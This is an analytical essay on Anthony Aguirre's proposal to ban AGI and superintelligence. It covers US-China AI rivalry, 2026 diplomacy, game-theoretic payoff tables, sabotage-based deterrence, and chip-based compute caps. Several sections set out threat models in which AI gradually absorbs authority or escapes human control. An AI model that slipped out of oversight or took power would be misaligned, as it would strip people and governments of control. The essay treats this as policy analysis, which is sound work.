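# Keep the Future Human on international coordination and the US-China AI race

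## Are the United States and China racing to AGI, and would either stop?

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should stop anyone from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and intelligence at least equal to that of top human experts. He wants an even firmer ban on superintelligence, more advanced AI that could outmatch whole companies or nations. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, but the essay gives his own views. The most common objection to such proposals is that China will continue if the United States holds back. Whether this objection holds depends partly on what the two countries are doing.

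### The race as Aguirre describes it

Governments that want AGI mostly cite faster science and economic growth as their reasons in public. Aguirre accepts that these motives are real but thinks they are incomplete. He writes that when certain military and national security leaders meet behind closed doors, they ask "how do we get this first?" rather than how to avoid the risks. In his account, they see a possible revolution in military affairs, perhaps the largest since nuclear weapons, and fear that the first country to get AGI would gain a lead nobody could overturn. Aguirre cites no document or official for this account, but similar thinking is easy to find in public. President Trump told reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

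This fear makes it hard for anyone to propose a pause, because someone will always answer that "they" will rush ahead. Aguirre points out that "they" means China to Americans, the United States to the Chinese, and both to Europeans or Indians. As long as one party is committed to racing, the others feel they can't stop. Aguirre thinks the race rests on a mistake, because a state that built superintelligence would not gain its power, but a government that doesn't believe this has strong reason to keep going.

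Aguirre accuses AI companies of using the same argument, rivalry with China, to resist any constraint on their work, and gives Meta as an example. In a document on its approach to frontier AI, Meta argued that America must cement its lead in innovation, growth and national security by releasing its most powerful models openly, which also gives them to America's rivals. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended open release in a July 2024 essay. He wrote that closing the models would not keep them from China, since adversaries are good at espionage and a model fits on a thumb drive. That partly answers the charge that Meta's position is incoherent, but it makes the race a worse excuse for avoiding regulation, because America gains very little by building faster if rivals will get every model anyway.

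### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The plainest official statement of the race view came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. Its leading recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a Defense Department priority rating that would put AI projects first in line for supplies. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Aguirre remarks that the Commission's report contained surprisingly little justification for the recommendation.

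He also thinks the project would backfire because it would hardly speed up progress, would prompt China to start an equivalent, and would make agreements between the two countries harder to reach. His claim about speed is the best supported. He estimates that AI companies were already spending tens of times what the Manhattan Project cost and employing thousands of the best technical people in the world. A defender of the Commission could answer that a state project would improve security more than speed, and Aguirre concedes elsewhere that private firms would struggle to protect a model from theft by a powerful nation. His prediction about China is a plausible guess.

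Trump did compare the urgency of the Genesis Mission to that of the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025. But the mission applies AI to scientific research, and acquiring AGI is not its stated purpose.

### What China is after

Several analysts dispute Helberg's claim about China. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology analyst Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* in August 2025 that Silicon Valley was fixated on AGI while China concentrated on putting existing AI to work. The "AI Plus" policy that China's State Council issued the same month fits that description. It aims for AI agents and AI-enabled devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that the Chinese state was racing for superintelligence and worried that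 American talk of a race could start one.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology read the evidence differently. In 2025 work on AI development in Wuhan, they and their colleagues argued that China is pursuing AGI by routes Western observers tend to overlook, such as AI that learns by acting in the physical world. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, also called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but the phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

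The companies have been clearer about their aims. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that AGI is his company's goal. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only the beginning and that the ultimate aim was superintelligence.

These pictures are compatible, because the Chinese state can prioritize factories and hospitals while its best AI companies pursue AGI with its tolerance or support. So "race" probably overstates how committed the Chinese government was to AGI, at least in 2025. But capable Chinese companies are close behind, and the objection to an American pause requires only that, not a Chinese Manhattan Project.

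In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Such estimates can cover only models that outsiders can test, so they exclude any models either side keeps in-house.

China looks further behind in hardware. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own chip stack (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent was defending the administration's chip restrictions, which gave him a reason to sound confident.

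### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

American labs' seven-month lead is small. It would be gone in seven months if they stopped and Chinese labs kept their pace, or in fourteen if they only halved their speed. After that, Chinese companies would have the most advanced AI, and any safety rules the United States had adopted would apply only to companies that had fallen behind.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner added that people who worry about safety should want a large American lead, because it would allow the United States to slow down at the most dangerous moment and get safety right. Bessent told CNBC that American labs had to stay ahead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were already playing a part in cyberattacks.

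Chinese labs probably wouldn't keep their pace with nobody ahead of them to learn from, since following is generally easier than leading. Catching up would then take them longer than seven months, perhaps much longer, but a long enough American pause would still erase the lead.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also dialed back his company's development, ABC News reported. Neither waited for China, which complicates the idea that nobody can slow down alone. But Amodei warned in the same announcement that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk." The slowdowns were voluntary, partial steps by companies near the front, and they are little evidence of whether a government would accept a binding halt.

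Aguirre replies to the objection that he wants countries to stop together, not the United States to stop alone. He includes the runaway to superintelligence among the things that countries must prohibit jointly, since a developer can usually get around a local ban by moving. Under a mutual limit, both sides stop, so the United States doesn't lose its lead month by month. This is a good answer to the arithmetic above, but China might still refuse to sign, or sign and cheat.

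The objection also partly applies to the early part of Aguirre's program. He wants stronger oversight and legal liability to start immediately, without waiting for a treaty, and in the United States those would apply to American companies first. They would set those companies back far less than a halt would, but someone who thinks every month counts will still object.

### What the two governments have done

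Washington and Beijing talked about AI in the autumn of 2026, mostly through their trade negotiators. On September 20, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a communication channel, not as anything like a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

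China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, to discuss AI risks, so this was not their first dialogue on AI.

President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington later that week. By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026," while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" that would next meet "in November 2026." Despite its American name, the dialogue is not a negotiation about superintelligence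 in Aguirre's sense. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence," and the administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.

The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), although analysts saw value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating. The dialogue covers model testing and serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

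The Chinese side seems to have seen these gaps too. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators who said that time had been short in September and that the details would wait for November. Its list of those details, in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), is fairly basic:

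- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what follows if it doesn't
- how to bring other countries into the discussion

It is unclear whether the November meeting took place, as there is no known report of it. On October 8 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On November 24, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026), Gilad Abiri still described the meeting as set for that month.

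Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne reported that Bessent described an agreement on military AI, in which both leaders accepted that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would extend an understanding from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) carries the readout from the state news agency Xinhua. In it, Xi calls for coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but there is no mention of a military commitment. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers.

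### How far this is from a ban

Trump's tone on AI guardrails shifted that autumn, but he kept the condition that they not weaken America's position. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In early November, Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. At the Shenzhen summit, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bloomberg quoted him telling the leaders there that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation." Taken literally, the November condition allows a limit on both countries, since that need not put America behind, but his rejection of global rules makes it hard to believe he meant that.

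China sounds more open to regulation. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. At the September summit, Xi said that AI should always be under human control. Aguirre thinks nobody can control superintelligence, so he could argue that a state that insists on human control must refuse to build it. Beijing has not publicly drawn that conclusion. The 2023 initiative also stresses every country's equal right to develop AI and opposes technological barriers, so China would be wary of any limit enforced through chips that America and its allies control.

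Both governments have accepted that AI could cause an emergency they would need to discuss. A decision not to build superintelligence would require much more: an agreed definition of what is off limits, a way to check compliance, and above all a shared belief that winning the race is not worth it. Abiri points out that an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong, and he suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Even that modest step would only regulate how companies release AI, while Aguirre wants to prohibit some of it from being built at all. Shortly before the September summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down" but had plenty to talk about. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami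 in mid-December, where the main unfinished business is import duties and the tariff truce.

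## Why would restraint serve each state's own interest?

Aguirre argues that the United States and China would each harm their own interests by building AGI, even by building it first. Governments that race to build AGI assume that they could control it and that it would give power to whoever has the most of it. Aguirre thinks both assumptions are probably wrong.

### Four ways a race could end

Aguirre imagines a company, perhaps working with its government, that is close to building AI that can rapidly improve itself. He sees only four ways for the race to end from there:

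1. An agreement or outside force stops it.
2. One side develops strong AGI and then stops everyone else.
3. The racers destroy each other's capacity to race.
4. Several racers reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Aguirre wants the first ending, reached by agreement. But in June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that he saw "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement.

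Governments that race are hoping to win. Getting AGI first wouldn't be enough, because the others would soon have it too, so the winner would need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to stop or dominate all rivals. Aguirre argues that using new military capabilities to do this would mean war, and that using cyberattacks would lead to escalation and then war. He doesn't believe that an AGI could talk other countries into quitting, or make its owner rich enough to buy them.

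Keep the Future Human also argues that if Beijing thought an American AI project was close to completion, it would see a threat whether or not the Americans could control the system. An uncontrolled system would endanger every country, and a controlled one would endanger every country that didn't own it. Washington would reason the same way about a breakthrough in China, India or the United Arab Emirates. Either government would therefore have a strong motive to steal the rival system or destroy it before it was finished.

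The attacks might start small, with sabotage of training runs or strikes on chip factories. But each side would think its survival was at stake, so Aguirre expects the attacks to continue until either nobody can race or nobody can attack. He thinks this third ending would probably involve a catastrophic war.

In the fourth, the racers have no time for the careful work that control requires, and the AI systems end up in charge. If the racers somehow kept control, several hostile powers would each have an extremely powerful weapon, and Aguirre again sees war as the likely result. He concludes that a race between the United States and China would only decide "which nation superintelligence gets first."

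This list leaves out a slow race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford, mostly supports Aguirre, but they argue that if AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial machinery did, other states could probably stay close to military parity. Nobody would then have a lead worth starting a war over. Aguirre's four endings cover every outcome only if AI improves itself quickly enough to open a large gap, which he does expect.

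### Why the winner wouldn't keep the power

Aguirre thinks people could lose control of AGI even if it never rebels. He describes a military commander whose enemy uses AI to make faster and better decisions. The commander has to rely on AI too, and its advice keeps turning out to be good. Eventually the commander's job is to click "yes, go ahead." No one decides to give up authority, but the AI ends up with it. This is what he means by saying that AGI absorbs power.

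Keep the Future Human argues that controlling superintelligence is close to impossible, and compares it to a fern trying to control General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the two are too different in speed and range of action for the rule to have any effect. The paper also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory that says, roughly, that a controller needs as many possible responses as the system it controls has ways to vary.

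Aguirre developed this argument in *Control Inversion* (2025), where he imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, almost 17 days pass at the company. Loyal employees can't wait that long for answers, so they work around the boss. In *Import AI 435*, Jack Clark (2025) of Anthropic, which is itself building advanced AI, called the analogy "quite persuasive." Aguirre concludes that whoever first built superintelligence would not control it for long, if at all.

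A benevolent AI wouldn't solve this problem for a government. On the podcast Clearer Thinking (2025), Aguirre pointed out that parents try hard to keep their children safe, but the children don't control them. A superintelligence might likewise treat people well without taking orders from the US or Chinese government. That could be good for humanity, but it isn't the outcome either government is racing to achieve.

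*Keep the Future Human* argues that if humanity loses control to AI, the US government loses control of the United States and the Chinese Communist Party loses control of China. It concludes that AI companies are taking part, whether they mean to or not, in the potential overthrow of their own governments. This argument should interest even officials who care only about their own position.

One objection, listed in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, is that people don't generally lose power by owning software that far outperforms them, even when it makes many decisions for them. Aguirre could reply that most such software is narrow or closely supervised, and that he doesn't object to tools of that kind.

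A more serious difficulty is that the analogies of the fern and the slow executive are about superintelligence, and Aguirre grants that one could argue that AGI at roughly human level would be manageable. A government might therefore plan to build AGI, use the advantage and go no further. Aguirre thinks it wouldn't be able to stop, because the same competition would push it on and AGI could improve itself. That seems likely in the middle of a race, but his claim that AGI absorbs power still depends heavily on AGI leading quickly to superintelligence.

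### A suicide race

Aguirre sees one way out of the trap in which nobody can stop alone, which is for the racers to realize that they are in a "suicide race" that nobody can win. He thinks the United States and the Soviet Union realized this near the end of the Cold War. Scientists had predicted a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. That meant a nuclear attack would be disastrous for the attacker even if nobody fired back. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought," and major arms reduction treaties followed in 1987 and 1991.

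Aguirre probably gives nuclear winter too much credit for ending the arms race. Gorbachev also wanted to relieve a struggling economy, and knowing that a war would be suicidal hadn't been enough by itself. Both sides had believed for decades that retaliation would make nuclear war ruinous, yet they kept building weapons, and the Soviet stockpile peaked only around 1986.

The nuclear analogy also understates Aguirre's case in another respect. A country can build nuclear weapons and leave them in their silos, so the superpowers had to avoid using them. If Aguirre is right about superintelligence, building it would itself be fatal. But leaders would have to believe this before anyone had seen it happen, and he expects that to take either an intense public education effort or a significant disaster caused by AI.

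### A trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion without taking a position on how likely loss of control is. They start from race advocates' own assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

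To give a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, superintelligence would have to undermine that country's ability to retaliate, and that prospect could make the country strike first. Secrecy wouldn't help much, because it would give rivals more reason to attack the project, and without it they could spy on the project, copy it and keep up. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to military conflict.

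The speed needed for a decisive advantage also makes loss of control more likely. The leader's AI must improve so fast that no one can catch up, and the faster it improves, the less time there is to work out how to control it.

For these reasons they call the race a trust dilemma, in which restraint is each side's best choice provided it trusts the other to hold back too. They reject the common view that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, so each side does best by matching the other's choice.

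A different set of numbers, which comes from neither Aguirre nor Katzke and Futerman, illustrates how the result depends on the chance of keeping control. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side. If one country races alone and keeps control of its AI, it gets 5 and its restrained rival gets −5. If it loses control, both get −10. If both race, either may win, so each averages 0 if the winner keeps control and gets −10 if not. The winner is less likely to keep control when both race, because both are in a hurry.

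| Average payoff | Control chance 50% (one racer) or 40% (two) | Control chance 95% (one racer) or 90% (two) |
|---|---|---|
| Each side, if both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| The only racer | −2.5 | 4.25 |
| The only racer's rival | −7.5 | −5.25 |
| Each side, if both race | −6 | −1 |

When control is doubtful, the states face a trust dilemma, in which each does best by matching its rival. If the rival shows restraint, restraint yields 3 and racing −2.5; if the rival races, racing yields −6 and restraint −7.5. When control is very likely, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the rival does, although both end up with −1 when they could have had 3. With these payoffs, racing alone beats mutual restraint only if the chance of control is above about 87%.

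Katzke and Futerman argue that checks on an agreement could work even if they were far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. The illustration supports this argument when control is doubtful. In the 50% case, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 21% likely to do the same. But if the chance of control were 80% with one country racing and 75% with both, it would need to be about 78% sure that its rival would hold back. Good verification therefore matters most when leaders are fairly confident about control.

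Aguirre's own view of superintelligence is more extreme. If the chance of control is zero, a country that races gets −10 whatever its rival does, so it gains nothing by racing even if its rival won't stop.

The choice is easier for most countries, because they have no realistic chance of winning the race but would still be harmed by it. They should therefore want the countries that are racing to stop.

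### Leaders who expect to keep control

The argument will not persuade a president who thinks engineers will probably keep superintelligence under control, and it may not persuade one who has serious doubts. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." They warn that officials who think that way might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. In the illustration above, racing alone starts to look better than mutual restraint at a risk of roughly 13%.

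Katzke and Futerman's own example supports the same conclusion. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, they will race, because 10% is less than 20%. The obvious way to change their minds is an agreement that lowers the 20% to below 10%. But lowering it may depend on enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that a treaty would need little enforcement.

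People who are optimistic about controlling superintelligence might still accept a delay if the rival waits too, because they have good reason to want more time to solve the problem. In July 2026 the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen recommended a deal among all major powers to develop superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

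The history of nuclear weapons also counts against Aguirre's prediction of war. It shows that a frightening new weapon doesn't always lead its owner or its owner's rivals to attack. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and in those years neither country attacked the other's nuclear program. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials later considered crippling China's nuclear program, but the United States did neither.

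But the monopoly was not the safe win that racers hope for. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, far too few to dominate the Soviet Union, and it never stopped the Soviets from catching up, which they did partly with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. A superintelligence that threatened to give its owner permanent dominance would be more provocative than the monopoly was, and a rival today could try to sabotage it with a cyberattack. War is likely enough to worry about, but Aguirre goes too far when he calls it one of only two possible results of a race.

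### The case for a democratic lead

Some people accept that a race is dangerous but still want to win it, because they fear a world run by an authoritarian superpower even more. Katzke and Futerman quote two of them. Aschenbrenner wrote that countries with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it. In 2024, Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority," which he hoped could lead to an "eternal 1991," a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

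The phrase also shows why Beijing and Moscow would feel threatened. But Katzke and Futerman also argue that the United States could lose its own liberal democracy by winning a race meant to protect it. An AI that could overpower every foreign army could overpower domestic opponents too, so the few people in charge of it, whether at a company or in the national security establishment, would find a coup much easier. Because they would have developed it quickly and in secret, Congress and the public would have had little chance to build in safeguards.

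This is a good reason to prefer mutual restraint to an American victory, but a weaker reason to prefer a Chinese victory to an American one, and Aschenbrenner thinks the choice is between those two victories. To add his fear to the illustration, suppose one side considers a rival's victory as bad as losing control of AI, so that the rival's victory scores −10 instead of −5. In the 50% case, that side still does best to show restraint if its rival does, but it now needs to be about 35% sure that the rival will, up from 21%. Fear of an authoritarian win is therefore a reason to demand strong proof that China has stopped, but it doesn't justify racing if China has.

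### Deterrence instead of agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues share most of Aguirre's diagnosis. They argue that a rival's AI project threatens a state's survival whether the rival loses control of the AI or keeps it, and they expect an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence to provoke China. But they consider a voluntary moratorium unrealistic, because armed forces want capabilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

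Hendrycks and colleagues rely on sabotage instead. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would begin with spying and covert tampering, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, to strikes on data centers. Burying the data centers to protect them would make construction take three to five times as long, and hackers and insiders could still get at them. Knowing this, no state would bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this situation already exists by default and needs no lengthy treaty negotiations.

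Aguirre sees these same attacks as the path to his third ending. The disagreement is mainly about whether sabotage would stay limited. Hendrycks and colleagues point to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities without starting a war. But Iran was much weaker than the countries it suspected, and China or the United States might respond very differently to an attack on its most valuable companies. Deterrence also requires each side to recognize when the other is getting close, and the signs in AI research aren't always clear.

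The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections, clear warnings about what would trigger an attack, and possibly joint off-switches. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades either. A state that accepted these measures would have taken several steps toward the agreement Aguirre wants, and the threat of sabotage would give it a reason to sign.

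### An "Apollo project" for national security

Aguirre doesn't tell governments to neglect AI. In place of a Manhattan Project for AGI, he suggests that the United States launch an "Apollo project" for controllable, secure and trustworthy systems. It could include four programs:

- security features built into AI chips, and the infrastructure to manage computing power with them
- mathematical methods to prove that an AI system has certain properties, such as a working off-switch
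- AI tools that rewrite the country's existing software so that it is verifiably secure
- a national investment in AI for scientific research

Trump's Genesis Mission resembles the last of these. The third would probably appeal most to a defense ministry, since it would make power grids and weapons harder to hack whatever China did. Aguirre adds that any AI in weapons or command systems must be trustworthy and secure, which he says current AI is not, and generals have their own reasons to agree.

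A ministry would also ask which military AI it could still use. Aguirre's limits would allow many such systems, because a drone or a missile defense system can be very capable without being general. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Britain introduced the first tanks in the First World War, but Germany made better use of them in the Second. They conclude that a country can fall behind even with the best technology if its armed forces don't adopt it well. For the next few years, then, an army might gain more from using existing AI well than from reaching AGI first.

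The ministry would still worry that China was secretly building AGI. Secure software and better drones might not be enough against a country with a controllable superintelligence, and they might not help at all if the superintelligence were uncontrollable. So a cautious defense minister would probably welcome the Apollo project but refuse to give up AGI for it without a reliable way to know that China had given it up too.

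## How would an agreement be made and checked?

Aguirre proposes limiting the computation that goes into AI and using the chips themselves to verify the limit, so that rivals can check on each other (Keep the Future Human, *How to not build AGI*).

Software is hard to control because anyone can copy it for almost nothing and send it across a border in seconds. But the most capable AI also needs huge amounts of compute, meaning calculations and the chips that perform them. Aguirre compares these chips to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He thinks the chips are easier to manage than uranium because manufacturers can build security features into them.

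Very few firms are involved in producing the chips, too. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the most advanced ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the vast majority, and a few companies, above all Nvidia, design them. Aguirre concludes that once a legal limit exists, only a handful of large companies would need to cooperate to check it.

### What the chips would do

Modern phones refuse to run unapproved system software, and Apple can lock a stolen one remotely. Such features rely on a secret cryptographic key inside the chip that even the owner can't read. The chip signs messages with this key, so whoever receives them knows which chip they came from. Aguirre wants AI chips to work in a similar way under a "governor," the party whose signed permission a chip needs in order to keep working. He lists several functions:

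- Location: the governor can find out where a chip is, and the chip can shut down if it is in the wrong place.
- Permitted connections: a chip links only to other chips on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
- Metered use: the governor licenses a certain amount of training or inference (running a finished model), after which the chip needs new permission.
- Speed limits: a model can't run faster than a set rate.
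- Attested training: the training process produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute that went into a model.

The location check depends on the speed of light. A station sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Light travels about 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, but the signal has to go there and back, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. Aguirre's formula ignores the return trip, so it makes the check look half as precise as it is. If a station in Singapore got such a reply, that would show that the chip wasn't in mainland China. Slow cables can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The check works only if the signing key stays inside the chip, since another device with a copy could answer in its place.

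By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chip. China would have reason to refuse this, because an American company could then switch off Chinese data centers. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in a chip it sold in China, and Nvidia denied building any. Aguirre mentions that control could be shared by requiring signatures from several governors, for example any three out of five. But if Washington and Beijing must both sign, either can shut down the other's AI during an unrelated dispute, and if a majority is enough, either can be outvoted.

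Aguirre says that current chips already have the hardware for a first version of this system, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training and hardware enforcement do not yet meet the standard that governance requires. Both could be right, because a first version might work well enough for companies that mostly want to comply. A treaty needs much stronger security, because the chips would have to resist a government that owned them and could study them in a laboratory for years.

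### The two caps

Keep the Future Human proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations) on the total compute behind any AI output, and a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second (FLOP/s) on the speed at which an AI system runs. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Aguirre estimates that 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is the speed of about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the speed cap corresponds to about 100,000.

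A cluster running at the speed cap would reach the total cap in 10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. A cluster at the reporting speed would take just as long to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors who knew a cluster's size could therefore estimate how soon it could break the limit.

Under the accounting rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the total covers every computation that could have changed the output, from the final training run to the work of other AI models that supplied training data. If a small model learned from a large model's answers, the large model's compute would count toward the small model's total. The count stops only where a human has significantly changed the material. These rules prevent developers from evading the cap by training a small model on a big one, but they also require someone to keep honest records of where the data came from, because a chip's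 own meter isn't enough.

When Aguirre published the essay in March 2025, no AI system had reached the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. The newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic probably have. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The compute used to train the largest models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate it would have passed the cap around the beginning of 2026. The companies don't publish their figures, so there is no confirmed list of models above the cap.

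This makes the cap harder to adopt than it was in 2025. Aguirre would prohibit training and deploying models above the cap until countries agreed to lift it. So a government that adopted it now might have to withdraw products people already use, unless it raised the cap or exempted existing models.

### From an American pause to a treaty

Keep the Future Human gives an example of how countries could implement the caps. First, the US executive branch cites national security and asks companies not to start any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request covers every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips manufactured there. The US government urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift its pause if they refuse.

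Keep the Future Human proposes that, within about a year, the US government require companies to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. The government would also set rules for chip makers, who could meet many of them at first by updating the software on existing chips. Any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote governor.

The United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips then negotiate a treaty. The treaty creates an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Members hold their own chip makers to rules at least as strict as the American ones, and chip owners report their compute to both the new agency and their governments. Members also restrict exports of high-end chips to countries that don't join.

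In the last step, the chips report directly to the agency, so no member has to rely on another government's figures. The agency and its members agree on compute limits, which each member makes law. The agency can lower the limits if better algorithms make smaller amounts of compute dangerous, or raise them if developers can prove that larger systems are safe. But Aguirre doesn't say how the agency would decide if the United States and China disagreed.

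Taiwan would be a problem too, because it makes most of the chips but China regards it as part of its territory and would object to its signing as a country. A useful precedent is that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities in Taiwan even though Taiwan isn't a member.

### Who stops first?

The plan starts with one country pausing, even though Aguirre says the race makes it very difficult for anyone to stop unilaterally. But his pause is easier than a full halt because it is conditional and, when he proposed it, would have restricted American companies little at first, since none had reached the cap. It would also apply to some foreign companies, although the wording needs work because most American-designed AI chips are made in Taiwan. If the race is a trust dilemma, a limited first step could also help build the missing trust.

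The pause would require a greater sacrifice now that the leading companies have probably passed the cap. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

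A treaty would probably take longer than that. Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to take effect after it was proposed, and the EU's members weren't military rivals. An American president would therefore probably have to decide whether to lift the pause before there was a treaty to replace it. It would be safer for both countries to announce a pause on the same day, which they could arrange through the AI dialogue they agreed on in September 2026.

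### AGI below the caps

The caps are mainly meant to stop superintelligence. Keep the Future Human concedes that they probably wouldn't prevent an AGI powerful enough to cause severe harm unless they were quite low. Aguirre leaves that risk mostly to national law.

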